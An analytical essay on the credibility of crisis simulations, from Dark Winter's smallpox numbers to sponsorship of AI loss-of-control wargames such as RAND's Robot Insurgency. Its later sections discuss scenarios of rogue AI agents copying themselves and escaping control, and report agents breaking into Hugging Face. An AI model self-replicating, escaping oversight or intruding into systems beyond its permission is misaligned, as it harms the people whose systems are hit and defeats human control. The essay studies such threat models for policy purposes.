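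Other researchers gave lower figures. The British scientists Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated four to six infections per patient in a modern industrial country, according to CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001). They thought the figure might briefly reach 10 to 12 before doctors recognised the disease, and that estimates of 10 to 20 came from atypical outbreaks. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), most of whom worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), assumed three in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*. Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues (2006), in *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War and found a median of two in the first generation, with a range of 0 to 38.

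These figures don't all measure the same thing. Bhatnagar and colleagues' median comes from real outbreaks, in which some people were immune and health workers were often trying to stop the disease. Gani and Leach estimated its spread before anyone intervened. The choice of rate still matters greatly because its effect compounds with each generation of patients. The table starts from Dark Winter's 3,000 first infections and holds each rate constant.

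| Source of the rate | People each patient infects | Cases in the fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter | 10 | 3,000,000 |
| CIDRAP News, on Gani and Leach (middle of range) | 5 | 375,000 |
| Meltzer and colleagues | 3 | 81,000 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues (median) | 2 | 24,000 |

The first row matches the last slide the players saw, which projected 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by early February. A note for the briefer described these numbers as "highly speculative". The projection was a worst case, with no additional vaccine and no systematic containment of the disease. In *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, the organisers' journal article, O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) wrote that their assumptions weren't meant as "definitive mathematical predictors".

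That is a reasonable answer, but the players had less warning than the journal's readers. A slide at the first meeting gave the historical rate as 13 to 20 new infections per case and omitted the many outbreaks in which each case had infected two or three people. Nunn and his colleagues knew little about epidemics and could not tell that this was the high end. Gani and Leach's estimate of 10 to 12 supports the designers' figure for the early days, but the projection used ten for every generation, including people infected after the whole country knew about the attack.

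Some of the same people later assumed much less transmission. In Atlantic Storm, a 2005 smallpox exercise whose assumptions the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has published, each patient in the first generation infected three others, and each in the next infected an average of 0.25. If that lower rate continued, 3,000 initial infections would lead to about 560 cases in the fourth generation. The lower rate reflected effective countermeasures, which Dark Winter's players mostly lacked.

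### Its influence on vaccination policy

The organisers openly sought to influence policy. Lakoff quotes their aim of raising awareness among senior national security experts and prompting "actions that would improve prevention and response strategies". Pitt Med, a magazine of the university that later employed them, describes the exercise as intended to shock influential people in Washington. Tara O'Toole, one of the main designers, told the magazine that the exercise had "succeeded magnificently".

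The clearest evidence of the exercise's influence is who heard about it. Nunn testified to Congress a month later, and the organisers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney, Homeland Security Secretary Tom Ridge and leading members of Congress. According to Pitt Med, Cheney asked for his briefing soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government ordered new vaccine within a week of the briefing.

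This doesn't establish that the briefing caused the order. Pitt Med isn't an independent source, and the attacks would have made any government reconsider the threat of terrorism. The CDC already had a contract for 40 million doses, as the players learned in June. In October, somebody mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists, and by March 2002 a company had a contract for 209 million doses. Dark Winter may well have sped up the order, but it was one of several pressures in the same direction.

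Its influence on who should receive the vaccine is harder to trace. In June 2002 the CDC's advisers recommended vaccinating only small teams of people who would deal with the first cases, up to about 20,000 in all. In July the *New York Times* reported plans to vaccinate half a million. In October the advisers raised their estimate to about 500,000, because state officials had pointed out that patients would go to the nearest hospital, not a designated one. That December President Bush announced that up to half a million civilian health workers could volunteer for vaccination and that about as many troops and other personnel would be vaccinated.

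Cheney reportedly wanted to go further and vaccinate widely before any attack, according to *Policy Context of Smallpox Preparedness*, an account by an Institute of Medicine committee published by National Academies Press. It notes that there is little information about how the top of the government reached its decision, so any link to Cheney's briefing is uncertain. It also reports that D. A. Henderson, who had founded the Johns Hopkins centre, opposed widespread vaccination on safety grounds and may have influenced Bush's caution. Dark Winter's institution was therefore on the cautious side, at least at first.

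In December 2002 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison used Dark Winter as evidence in a Washington Post opinion piece, *Unprepared for Smallpox*, which urged Bush to postpone an attack on Iraq until Americans were better protected. He wrote that the exercise offered "clues about likely consequences" of a smallpox attack, and cited its 3 million cases and 1 million deaths without saying that these were a speculative worst case. Levine had warned RAND in 1964 that readers would take a game's result for a finding, as Allison did here.

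The vaccination campaign went badly. Several hospitals refused to take part because of the risks, and fewer than 40,000 civilian health workers had been vaccinated when the campaign ended in June 2003. In earlier use, the vaccine had killed one or two of every million people vaccinated for the first time and caused serious reactions in many more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Smallpox Vaccine Stockpile and Vaccination Policy*. No smallpox attack came, and American inspectors found no smallpox weapons in Iraq after the invasion.

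The absence of an attack doesn't show that the government was wrong to prepare, but the stockpile is easier to defend than vaccinating people in advance. Vaccine in storage harms nobody, and in 2022 the United States used a newer smallpox vaccine from its stockpile against mpox, a related disease. Vaccinating people in advance puts them at risk immediately, so justifying it required a much better estimate of the likelihood of an attack, which Dark Winter couldn't provide.

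### Lakoff's argument

Lakoff explains why the organisers needed an exercise. In the 1990s a group of scientists and security experts believed the United States was dangerously exposed to biological attack, but no such attack had ever happened on a large scale, so they could only describe what would happen if one did. Officials had plenty of other threats to think about, including computer failures at the turn of the millennium and the rise of China, and nobody could say how likely a mass biological attack was. Even Henderson told a meeting in 1999 that one was unlikely, though it would be a catastrophe.

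In Lakoff's account, the exercise solved this problem by having the players act for two days as if the attack had happened. Its likelihood no longer mattered, and they could only notice what the country lacked. They left with a strong sense of urgency about an event that was still hypothetical. He thinks the organisers chose the players partly because current officials would find their accounts of the exercise credible.

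People who hadn't played then came to share the urgency. John Hamre, who ran one of the partner think tanks, showed a congressional committee a video of the exercise and warned that it had been "too real". The chairman said he felt as if he had been in the middle of a film. When he had asked his staff how the country finally controlled the epidemic, they told him that it didn't. Hamre concluded that there would have to be many more exercises. The CDC later paid for a national programme of exercises, which RAND designed and ran.

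Lakoff doesn't accuse anyone of lying or claim that the vulnerabilities were imaginary. The players learned that state and federal officials would quarrel over who controlled the National Guard and that hospitals had no spare capacity, and both were worth knowing.

The best reply to him is that cheap preparation can be worthwhile even when nobody can measure the likelihood, though this justifies the stockpile much better than it justifies vaccinating half a million people. The anthrax letters, which killed five people and made Dark Winter look prophetic within four months, are a weaker reply because anthrax doesn't spread from person to person as smallpox does. They showed that someone would use a biological weapon in the United States, but not how many people a smallpox patient infects or whether terrorists could obtain the virus.

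### Event 201

Johns Hopkins ran Event 201 in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Sixteen leaders from business, government and public health took part in the three-and-a-half-hour exercise, which anyone could watch online, according to a press notice on Newswise (2019). In the scenario, a new coronavirus spreads from pig farms in Brazil to every country and kills 65 million people in 18 months.

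Within three months, a real coronavirus was spreading in China. People online claimed that the exercise had predicted the outbreak, or even that its sponsors had planned it. The organisers replied on 24 January 2020 in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise*. They wrote that they had modelled a fictional pandemic and had explicitly told people that it wasn't a prediction. They added that they weren't now predicting 65 million deaths from the new virus, in a passage quoted in Snopes' *Did Health Experts ‘Predict’ New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?*

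The conspiracy claim is very weak. Two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks, so anyone designing a pandemic exercise had an obvious reason to choose one. The organisers also invited the press, which people secretly planning a pandemic would be unlikely to do. The rumours continued anyway, and in December 2021 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021) had to explain that another of its scenarios, written years earlier about vaccines and public communication, wasn't a prediction either. The organisers' openness mainly helped fact-checkers, who could cite what had been disclosed.

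The conspiracy claims drew attention away from a more reasonable criticism, that the exercises taught lessons chosen beforehand. Eric Toner of Johns Hopkins called the centre's exercises "primarily educational tools" in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*. He also said they were meant to show leaders that a severe pandemic could be as disruptive as a national security crisis. The organisers have described Event 201 as illustrating where partnerships between governments and business "will be necessary", and the World Economic Forum exists largely to promote such partnerships. On 17 January 2020 the three hosts published seven recommendations calling for such cooperation.

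The hosts put their names on the exercise and published their recommendations online, so the charge of disguised lobbying doesn't fit. A viewer could still ask whether a panel that included several business leaders was likely to conclude that governments should manage without them.

Covid-19 made Event 201's choice of virus look prescient and confirmed that a pandemic could wreck economies and spread false information, but it didn't confirm the exercise's numbers. Countries reported about 7 million deaths over three years, roughly a ninth of the fictional toll in twice the time, though the true total is certainly higher. The scenario also assumed that no vaccine would be available in the first year, but Britain approved one in December 2020.

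### The Transition Integrity Project

The next dispute was political and much more bitter. Rosa Brooks, a law professor at Georgetown University, and the historian Nils Gilman founded the Transition Integrity Project to examine what could go wrong in the 2020 American presidential election. In June 2020 more than 100 people, including former officials and campaign staff, played four exercises online. Each started from a different result: an unclear one, a clear win for Joe Biden, a narrow win for Biden, and a win for Donald Trump in the Electoral College but not the popular vote. Teams played the campaigns, elected officials of both parties, the federal government and the media, and dice settled uncertain moves.

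Every scenario except a clear Biden win came close to a constitutional breakdown or street violence. The project's report, published that August, predicted that Trump would contest a defeat by legal and other means, and advised officials to plan for it.

Critics on the right called the project partisan. Michael Anton, who had worked for Trump's National Security Council, went furthest, and suggested in September that Democrats were openly preparing a coup. The exercise in which Trump won best supported his claim. In it, the team playing Biden, led by the Democratic strategist John Podesta, refused to concede and encouraged Democratic governors to send rival electors to Washington, and states on the West Coast threatened to leave the Union.

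The organisers replied that the exercises were neither plans nor predictions, and that they wanted to identify risks so that people could reduce them. Their report took no position on how Americans should vote. Anton's argument confuses what a player does in a game with what the player's party intends to do, and someone plotting a coup would be unlikely to publish the plot. The scenario he used is also the best evidence that the organisers did not steer the exercises, because they reported it even though it showed their supposed allies behaving badly.

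A milder version of the charge is harder to dismiss. The project called its players bipartisan, but its best-known Republicans, such as Michael Steele and Bill Kristol, opposed Trump. The teams playing Trump's side were therefore largely guessing how people they disliked would behave. Levine's objection about "ersatz people" applies here, and readers could see the problem at once.

The project's main worry proved justified. Trump lost the 2020 election and refused to concede, his supporters in seven states signed papers claiming to be the rightful electors, and a crowd stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021. It is therefore unfair to call the project's warning alarmist, though these events don't show that every part of the exercises was accurate. Neither the 2020 nor the 2024 election tested how Democrats would react to winning the popular vote but losing the Electoral College. Biden won both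 in 2020, and Trump won both in 2024, when Kamala Harris conceded the day after the election.

### The Brennan Center's exercises

The Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal-leaning law and policy institute in New York, ran five exercises in May and June 2024 about what might happen if an authoritarian president took office. The journalist Barton Gellman led them. About 175 people took part, and the organisers stressed that they included Republicans, Democrats and independents. The fictional president used powers such as sending troops into cities, in line with what Trump and his allies had said they would do. The players who tried to restrain him mostly struggled.

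Stressing the mixed guest list was a sensible response to what had happened in 2020, because it makes it harder to call the exercises one party's plan. But a Republican player may still regard Trump as a would-be autocrat, which is the premise a sceptic would want to question. The organisers could have reported how many of their players had voted for Trump. Experiments on trust in sources can help to show whether a mixed panel makes outsiders trust an exercise more.

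Trump won that November, and in June 2025 he sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles over the governor's objections. The organisers had started from public promises, which makes the resemblance less remarkable, but it supports their decision to take those promises seriously. Their result that resistance would mostly fail is more open to dispute, since judges blocked some of Trump's later deployments.

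### What carries over to AI

Critics of Dark Winter could compare the designers' transmission rate of ten with dozens of past smallpox outbreaks and show that it was high. Designers of an AI loss-of-control scenario have to decide how fast rogue agents copy themselves and how fast defenders can remove the copies. As in an epidemic, the agents spread if each copy produces more than one surviving copy and die out if it produces fewer. Critics can't check these choices the same way, because nobody has 51 past escapes from which to work out a median, and the few real incidents ended too early to supply one.

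Even for smallpox, the data left some questions open. In January 2003, the Congressional Research Service described models that contradicted each other. An Emory University model found that vaccinating only patients' contacts could work almost as well as vaccinating everyone, while a Yale model found that mass vaccination would save far more lives. *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools*, an article about a working group that compared such models, describes them as a mixture of facts and hypotheses. It recommends sensitivity analysis, changing one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes.

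Even without data, organisers of AI exercises can write down the rate at which their agents spread, as Dark Winter's designers did, and then work out the story again with half that rate. If the agents then die out before the second turn, players should know that before they recommend anything.

The hosts of Event 201 could answer the rumours because the scenario, the players and the disclaimer had been public before the outbreak. AI companies keep their rehearsals private. If a catastrophe even loosely resembles a company's rehearsal, some people will say that the company knew about it or wanted it. The company will then have to publish its script under suspicion, and readers will have no way to check that it is the original.

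When a real event resembles their exercise, organisers may also be tempted to claim that it proves them right. Johns Hopkins did not, and denied having predicted Covid-19. The Institute for Security and Technology titled its commentary on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. But a script can get the opening right and still be wrong about the assumption its advice depends on. For Dark Winter that assumption was the rate of spread, and for Event 201 it was partly the wait for a vaccine. For a scenario such as RAND's Robot Insurgency, it is whether people can still stop the agents once they have escaped.

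## How sponsors and framing affect whether an exercise is trusted

Whether people trust an exercise is a separate matter from whether it is correct. The Transition Integrity Project was largely right about how Donald Trump would respond to losing the 2020 election, but critics on the right dismissed it as partisan. Dark Winter's designers assumed a debatable infection rate, yet the vice president still asked for a briefing.

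Perceived legitimacy is how far participants and outsiders accept an exercise as a fair way to learn about a problem. It doesn't measure accuracy, but it matters because officials are unlikely to act on even a good warning if they distrust the host, and admiration for the host may lead them to act on a bad one.

### What people judge

Perceived legitimacy has four parts. Competence means the organisers understand AI and know how to run a game. Independence means no one who would gain from a particular result was able to shape it. Openness means people can find out who paid, what the designers assumed and what happened during the exercise. Fairness to rival views means the exercise allows outcomes in which someone who doubts its premise turns out to be right.

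Competence and independence often conflict. According to Smith and colleagues, many players in the Robot Insurgency sessions said that AI talent is concentrated in the private sector. The people who best know how a model might escape therefore tend to work for companies that new rules would affect. A university economist has no such stake but may not know how a test environment works.

The same exercise can also satisfy its players and look suspicious to outsiders, because the two groups have different information. Players can tell whether the facilitator takes objections seriously, but they seldom see the organisers' finances. Readers of the after-action report can look up the funding but have to rely on the organisers' account of the discussion.

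Fairness is the hardest part to agree on. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), the tech-culture scholar Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of what she calls AI panic, objects to a documentary that placed the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky. She argues that treating two views as equal misleads people when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one of them. People who fear an AI catastrophe could make the same complaint about a panel that gave half its time to someone who laughs at the idea.

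Organisers can test whether an exercise is fair to sceptics by asking one beforehand what she thinks would happen, which is a better test than a film allows. If she expects engineers to contain the agents within a day, and no decision in the script leads to that outcome, the exercise is unfair to her even if she gets equal time to speak.

### Changing the name on a report

In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2017), the Canadian political scientist Carey Doberstein tested how much an organisation's name affects the credibility of research. He gave policy analysts in British Columbia's provincial government summaries of research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets couples share income to reduce their tax. He randomly changed the stated authors for half of the analysts and left the text alone. The analysts rated each summary on a four-step scale from very credible to not credible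 at all.

Doberstein describes two of the results in *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, an article for a general audience in Public Health Post. Analysts who knew that a minimum-wage study came from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, gave it the lowest average rating of all the studies on that subject. When the same text appeared under the names of University of Toronto academics, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300 percent. When a study that really was by Toronto economists appeared under the name of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, its odds of a higher rating fell by 68 percent.

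Odds are easy to misread. As an invented example, suppose half of the analysts would have called a study at least "somewhat credible". Nearly quadrupling the odds would raise that share to almost 80 percent, and cutting them by 68 percent would lower it to about 24 percent.

Overall, analysts trusted academics most, think tanks less and research-based advocacy groups least. Doberstein repeated the experiment with a larger sample in the governments of Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, and *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) reports the same pattern. Analysts had much less trust in sources they saw as more ideological.

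Doberstein thinks some scepticism of think tanks is prudent, because many reliably reach conclusions that suit their politics. But he told UBC Okanagan News in *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016) that analysts seemed to be taking shortcuts and "giving academics a free pass". Readers of an after-action report from an AI crisis exercise have good reason to care who wrote it, because they can't check it against the session itself. Trusting academics by default is also a risk, since the university researchers behind Intelligence Rising built their own views into the game too.

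Doberstein's experiment is only indirect evidence about exercises. The analysts read short texts about familiar tax and wage policies, and the two think tanks he describes have well-known political leanings. RAND might be trusted more, since he makes an exception for the handful of think tanks with no obvious ideology. Players also spend two hours with their hosts, which could outweigh or reinforce the effect of the sponsor's name. Doberstein's article for a general audience leaves out the number of analysts, which readers need to judge how precise the odds are.

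A trial in Peru suggests that officials respond to prestige as well as independence. Hawkins's *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge* describes messages inviting more than 2,000 Peruvian officials to use a website that summarised over 400 studies. The officials strongly preferred invitations from American students to those from Peruvian students. The messenger's gender made no difference, nor did telling officials that other people were interested. American students were presumably no more independent than Peruvian students, so their advantage probably came from status.

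Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, studied what officials value in the research itself. In November 2025 they showed 1,713 employees of American cities and counties side-by-side descriptions of two invented programmes. They randomly varied up to 15 facts about each programme and asked which, if either, the employees would recommend. The table gives some of the effects.

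| Change in the description | Rise in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 percentage points |
| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | 8.9 points |
| Sample of 5,000 people instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 points, which could be chance |

The officials also thought that programmes with large effects had better research behind them, even though the researchers had assigned the methods at random. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. Only 0.7 percent of the people they emailed replied, and nearly three-quarters of those who did leaned Democratic.

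An exercise has no effect size, but a dramatic ending could similarly make it seem more credible. If officials read after-action reports the way these two groups read research, a respected host and a striking result would earn more trust than a careful method. Organisers therefore have reason not to treat trust as proof that they did the work well.

All of these experiments tested documents or messages. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies who hosts or pays for an AI crisis exercise, or that measures how much an AI company's name would damage trust in one. A researcher could start cheaply by sending officials the same after-action report under the name of a think tank, a university, an AI company or a campaign group. The survey should ask about competence, independence, openness and fairness separately, because an AI company might score well on competence and badly on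 independence, and a single question about trust would not show the difference.

### Who paid for the Robot Insurgency

In the Robot Insurgency report, Smith and colleagues name eight donors who helped pay for the exercise, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn. They add that RAND's donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

Several donors on the list are connected. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Good Ventures is the couple's foundation. Tallinn made his fortune at Skype. He and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which calls them the AI safety movement's most influential donors. The list doesn't include amounts, so readers can't tell how much of the exercise these gifts paid for.

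RAND's other reports in the series have different funding statements. A report on 26 later games again names Good Ventures, but not Tallinn, and lists Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving. For the Societal Warfare games, RAND cites only its own resources, which include operating income, an investment fund and unrestricted gifts. Those gifts could come from the same donors, so this funding may be less independent than it sounds. The two sets of players reached much the same broad advice, which is weak evidence that the named donors' money didn't influence it.

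RAND has more than 380 funders, and governments pay for most of its research. In *How We're Funded*, RAND promises work "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" whoever the sponsor is. No organisation can guarantee that, because researchers bring opinions to their work and don't always notice them. Peer review helps, but the two reviewers whom Smith and colleagues thank also work at RAND.

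The statement about donors covers findings and recommendations. It leaves out the choice of subject, which is where the most serious criticism lies.

### Open Philanthropy's network and its critics

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study "potential risks from advanced AI" and $10 million in May to study biosecurity. The Politico article predates RAND's current AI exercises, so its criticism does not concern them.

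Both grants were for RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. This kept Open Philanthropy out of the details, but it gave the decisions to someone Politico calls a luminary of effective altruism, a movement close to the foundation. From September to December 2023, Matheny also served on a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest and called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

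In the month of the first grant, a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed several policy advocates a plan to make companies get a licence before working on advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked people to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman explained that the plan wasn't final. That is a normal reason to keep a draft private, but it is less convincing when about 40 congressional staff have already seen the draft.

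Lazzaro (2023), summarising Politico's investigation for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" in Washington. Politico's reporters found many of the fellowships on Horizon's own website, so "covertly" describes Alstott's email better than it describes the fellowships. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that the network was "all kind of hidden" and that its focus on catastrophe bordered on fearmongering.

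Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it was "misguided" to think its funders or grantees wanted to make money. He said the foundation supported many groups that didn't share its concerns about catastrophe. Horizon said it didn't screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks, though Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes. The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity.

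RAND's own staff had doubts too. Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, interviewed his Politico colleague Brendan Bordelon, who had obtained a recording of a meeting where employees raised concerns about RAND's work on AI. Some feared it was being used to put the movement's ideas into policy. RAND said the money didn't affect the substance of its recommendations. Bordelon thought most of the people involved sincerely believed in the danger. He saw a problem in the grants themselves, which came with few conditions beyond a subject to focus on. He thought this made them hard to refuse and made other experts reluctant to criticise the subject in public.

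A donor can skew which risks officials hear about without influencing anybody's findings. Suppose that two of ten AI researchers consider loss of control the gravest danger, and a donor funds only those two. Neither changes a word to please the donor, but officials receive two reports about loss of control and none about what worries the other eight. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which is critical of Matheny's record, concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

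RAND could fairly reply that every funder does this, since a defence ministry that commissions a study of missiles gets a report about missiles. But readers know what a defence ministry does, and few could say what Ergo Impact or DALHAP Investments, two of the other donors RAND lists, wants to learn. RAND could resolve much of the problem by saying whether any donor suggested loss of control as a subject and whether any saw the scenario in advance.

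Weiss-Blatt has spent years tracing the money behind warnings of AI catastrophe. Fortune (2025) reports her finding that a small group of donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, has given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest funder. In an earlier article she put the total at half a billion dollars. David Sacks cited her work to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Open Philanthropy disputed this and has said that AI is a minority of its work, that it has given far more to global health, and that it generally favours new technology.

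Her figures help show when opinions aren't independent. If 20 groups with the same donor all call for stricter rules, an official shouldn't treat them as 20 separate judgements. But the figures don't show that the groups are wrong, and Sacks needs further evidence to show that the public got its distrust from them. His side has money too. The Inquirer reports that he recently launched an AI super PAC, a committee that raises money to influence elections, and Bordelon described venture capital firms that want lighter rules.

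Moskovitz has tried to remove one ground for suspicion. In 2023 he promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. He can no longer get richer from the stake, but the charity's budget now depends partly on Anthropic's value, so a critic can still ask whether the charity would pay for research that might hurt the company.

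### Boss, players and sponsor

Donors are usually absent when people play. Stephen Downes-Martin, who had worked on military wargames for more than 30 years, was more concerned about the people who could interrupt a game. *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor* (Downes-Martin, 2014) compares the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor to the witches who lead Macbeth to ruin. Few of them are experts in designing games, he writes, but they often try to change a game, even during play.

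In the middle of one major game, Downes-Martin saw a senior officer and the sponsor's representative overrule the director and change the design, so nobody could compare what happened before the change with what happened after it. In another, he saw a retired three-star officer redesign the game while leading a team in it. A sponsor's staff once told him what their boss's top priority was, but when he insisted on meeting the boss, the boss contradicted them.

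The physicist David Goodstein studied scientific fraud and found that in nearly every case, the researchers thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected to reproduce a result exactly. Honest people can also fool themselves under these conditions, and AI crisis exercises can easily meet all three. Many designers have firm views about AI, think tanks need their next grant, and two groups of players never have the same discussion.

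Downes-Martin recommends that the director interview the sponsor for about an hour before designing anything. The director should ask what the sponsor wants, why they want it, and why they don't already have it. A fourth question, about when the sponsor will move to another post, matters mainly in the armed forces. The director then summarizes the answers in one to three pages for the sponsor to sign.

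The questions would help reveal why a sponsor wants an AI exercise. Suppose a campaign group says it wants officials to take loss of control seriously. Asked why, it says that they would then support mandatory audits. Asked why audits aren't already mandatory, it says that Congress isn't convinced. The director then knows that the exercise is meant to persuade. She can turn the job down, or run the exercise openly as advocacy and publish the signed page so that players know its purpose too.

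If a superior insists on a change during play, Downes-Martin thinks the director should explain the damage, obey a direct order, and record in the final report who made the change and its probable effect. He also prefers games whose budget the sponsor doesn't control. RAND's series comes close to this, because no client commissioned it. But that made RAND the boss, the sponsor and the designer, with no outsider to question why it wanted the exercise. In an AI company's private rehearsal, the company also employs the players.

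His advice relies too heavily on the game director. It assumes she is an expert with no stake in the result and protects her from interference by people who have one. In many AI exercises, the director wrote the scenario and already believes in the danger, so protecting her from interference also protects her assumptions. In those exercises, giving an outside critic the right to add a note to the final report would do more good than having a director more willing to resist interference.

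### A robot insurgency and a Chinese cyberattack

People may form an opinion of an exercise from its title alone. The title of RAND's "Robot Insurgency" implies that the agents are rebelling, although in the script nobody knows what they want. If the title was on the invitation, it would also have hinted at the culprit before play began.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) gave a duller title, "Congressional Wargame on AI-Enabled Cyber Threats to U.S. Critical Infrastructure", to a game it planned for members of Congress on 21 July 2026. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) says the game would include what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, reported the next day that representatives had weighed responses to Chinese attacks in a simulated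 crisis over Taiwan.

| | Robot Insurgency | CSIS game |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | AI agents that nobody controls | China |
| Target | Vehicles, robots, water and power systems | Critical infrastructure |
| Intended players | Officials and analysts | Members of two House committees |
| Money | RAND's income and gifts, with eight donors named | "General support to CSIS" |
| Open to outsiders | A report afterwards | A webcast of the opening remarks |

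An exercise about a hostile state may draw less suspicion than one about a rogue AI. No study seems to have tested this conjecture, but there are reasons to expect it. Officials already have agencies, budgets and intelligence reports devoted to China, while a rogue AI reminds many people of films. Sacks and Weiss-Blatt can link warnings about rogue AI to a known circle of donors. CSIS is also harder to accuse of spreading AI doom, because its own James Lewis has called the idea of an existential threat from AI nonsense.

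There are also reasons to doubt it. A game about a Chinese attack also assumes a capability that China may not have, and critics could accuse its host of encouraging an arms race. Members of a committee on China may simply be used to such games. The two exercises also differ in players, funding and format, so even if people did trust CSIS more, the villain might not be the reason.

RAND is well placed to test the conjecture. If it varied the culprit in turn 2 between groups, it could also ask each group how fair and realistic the exercise seemed. Asking readers to rate short descriptions of the two versions instead would take far fewer sessions.

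If the conjecture is right, it should worry people on both sides. An audience could accept technical assumptions in a scenario with a Chinese villain that it would question in a story about runaway agents. An organiser who mainly fears rogue AI might even write China into her script to get a hearing, which would hide her purpose. The choice of villain also came to look less obvious on the day scheduled for the CSIS game. OpenAI said that day that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and no hostile state had sent them.

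### What helps and what it costs

Disclosing who paid can lower trust at first. Doberstein's results suggest that some readers will mark down a report as soon as they see a name they associate with a cause. Leaving the name out is riskier, because a reporter may find it later and readers will then wonder what else the organisers left out. The Robot Insurgency report named its donors, but it came out after the last session, so players couldn't have learned the names from it. A facilitator could read them out at the start of a session.

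Mixed sponsorship makes an exercise easier to trust only if the sponsors want different things. Eight donors who share a worry about AI give less assurance than two who disagree about it, such as a foundation that fears extinction and an investor who wants fewer rules. Event 201 had three hosts, but all of them favoured closer partnership between governments and business. Opposed sponsors would check each other's assumptions, but they would also argue over the scenario for months and might settle on one too bland to teach much.

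Published materials let outsiders test an exercise instead of guessing at its sponsor's motives. A sceptic with the script, the rules and the list of options can run the session with her own guests and see whether they reach the same conclusions. Spohn and colleagues' results suggest that few officials would study the method themselves. They could still benefit if a few specialists studied it and reported back, much as most patients rely on regulators to read drug trials.

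Holding an exercise behind closed doors makes the players trust it more and everyone else trust it less. A member of Congress may admit in private that she has no idea who can order a power company offline, but she is unlikely to say so on a webcast. CSIS compromised by streaming the speeches and keeping the game private, so the public heard the prepared remarks but did not see the decisions. An organiser could do better by publishing the scenario, the options and the number of players who chose each one, without naming them. Voters could then learn, for example, that nine out of 12 representatives wanted to cut off a region's power.
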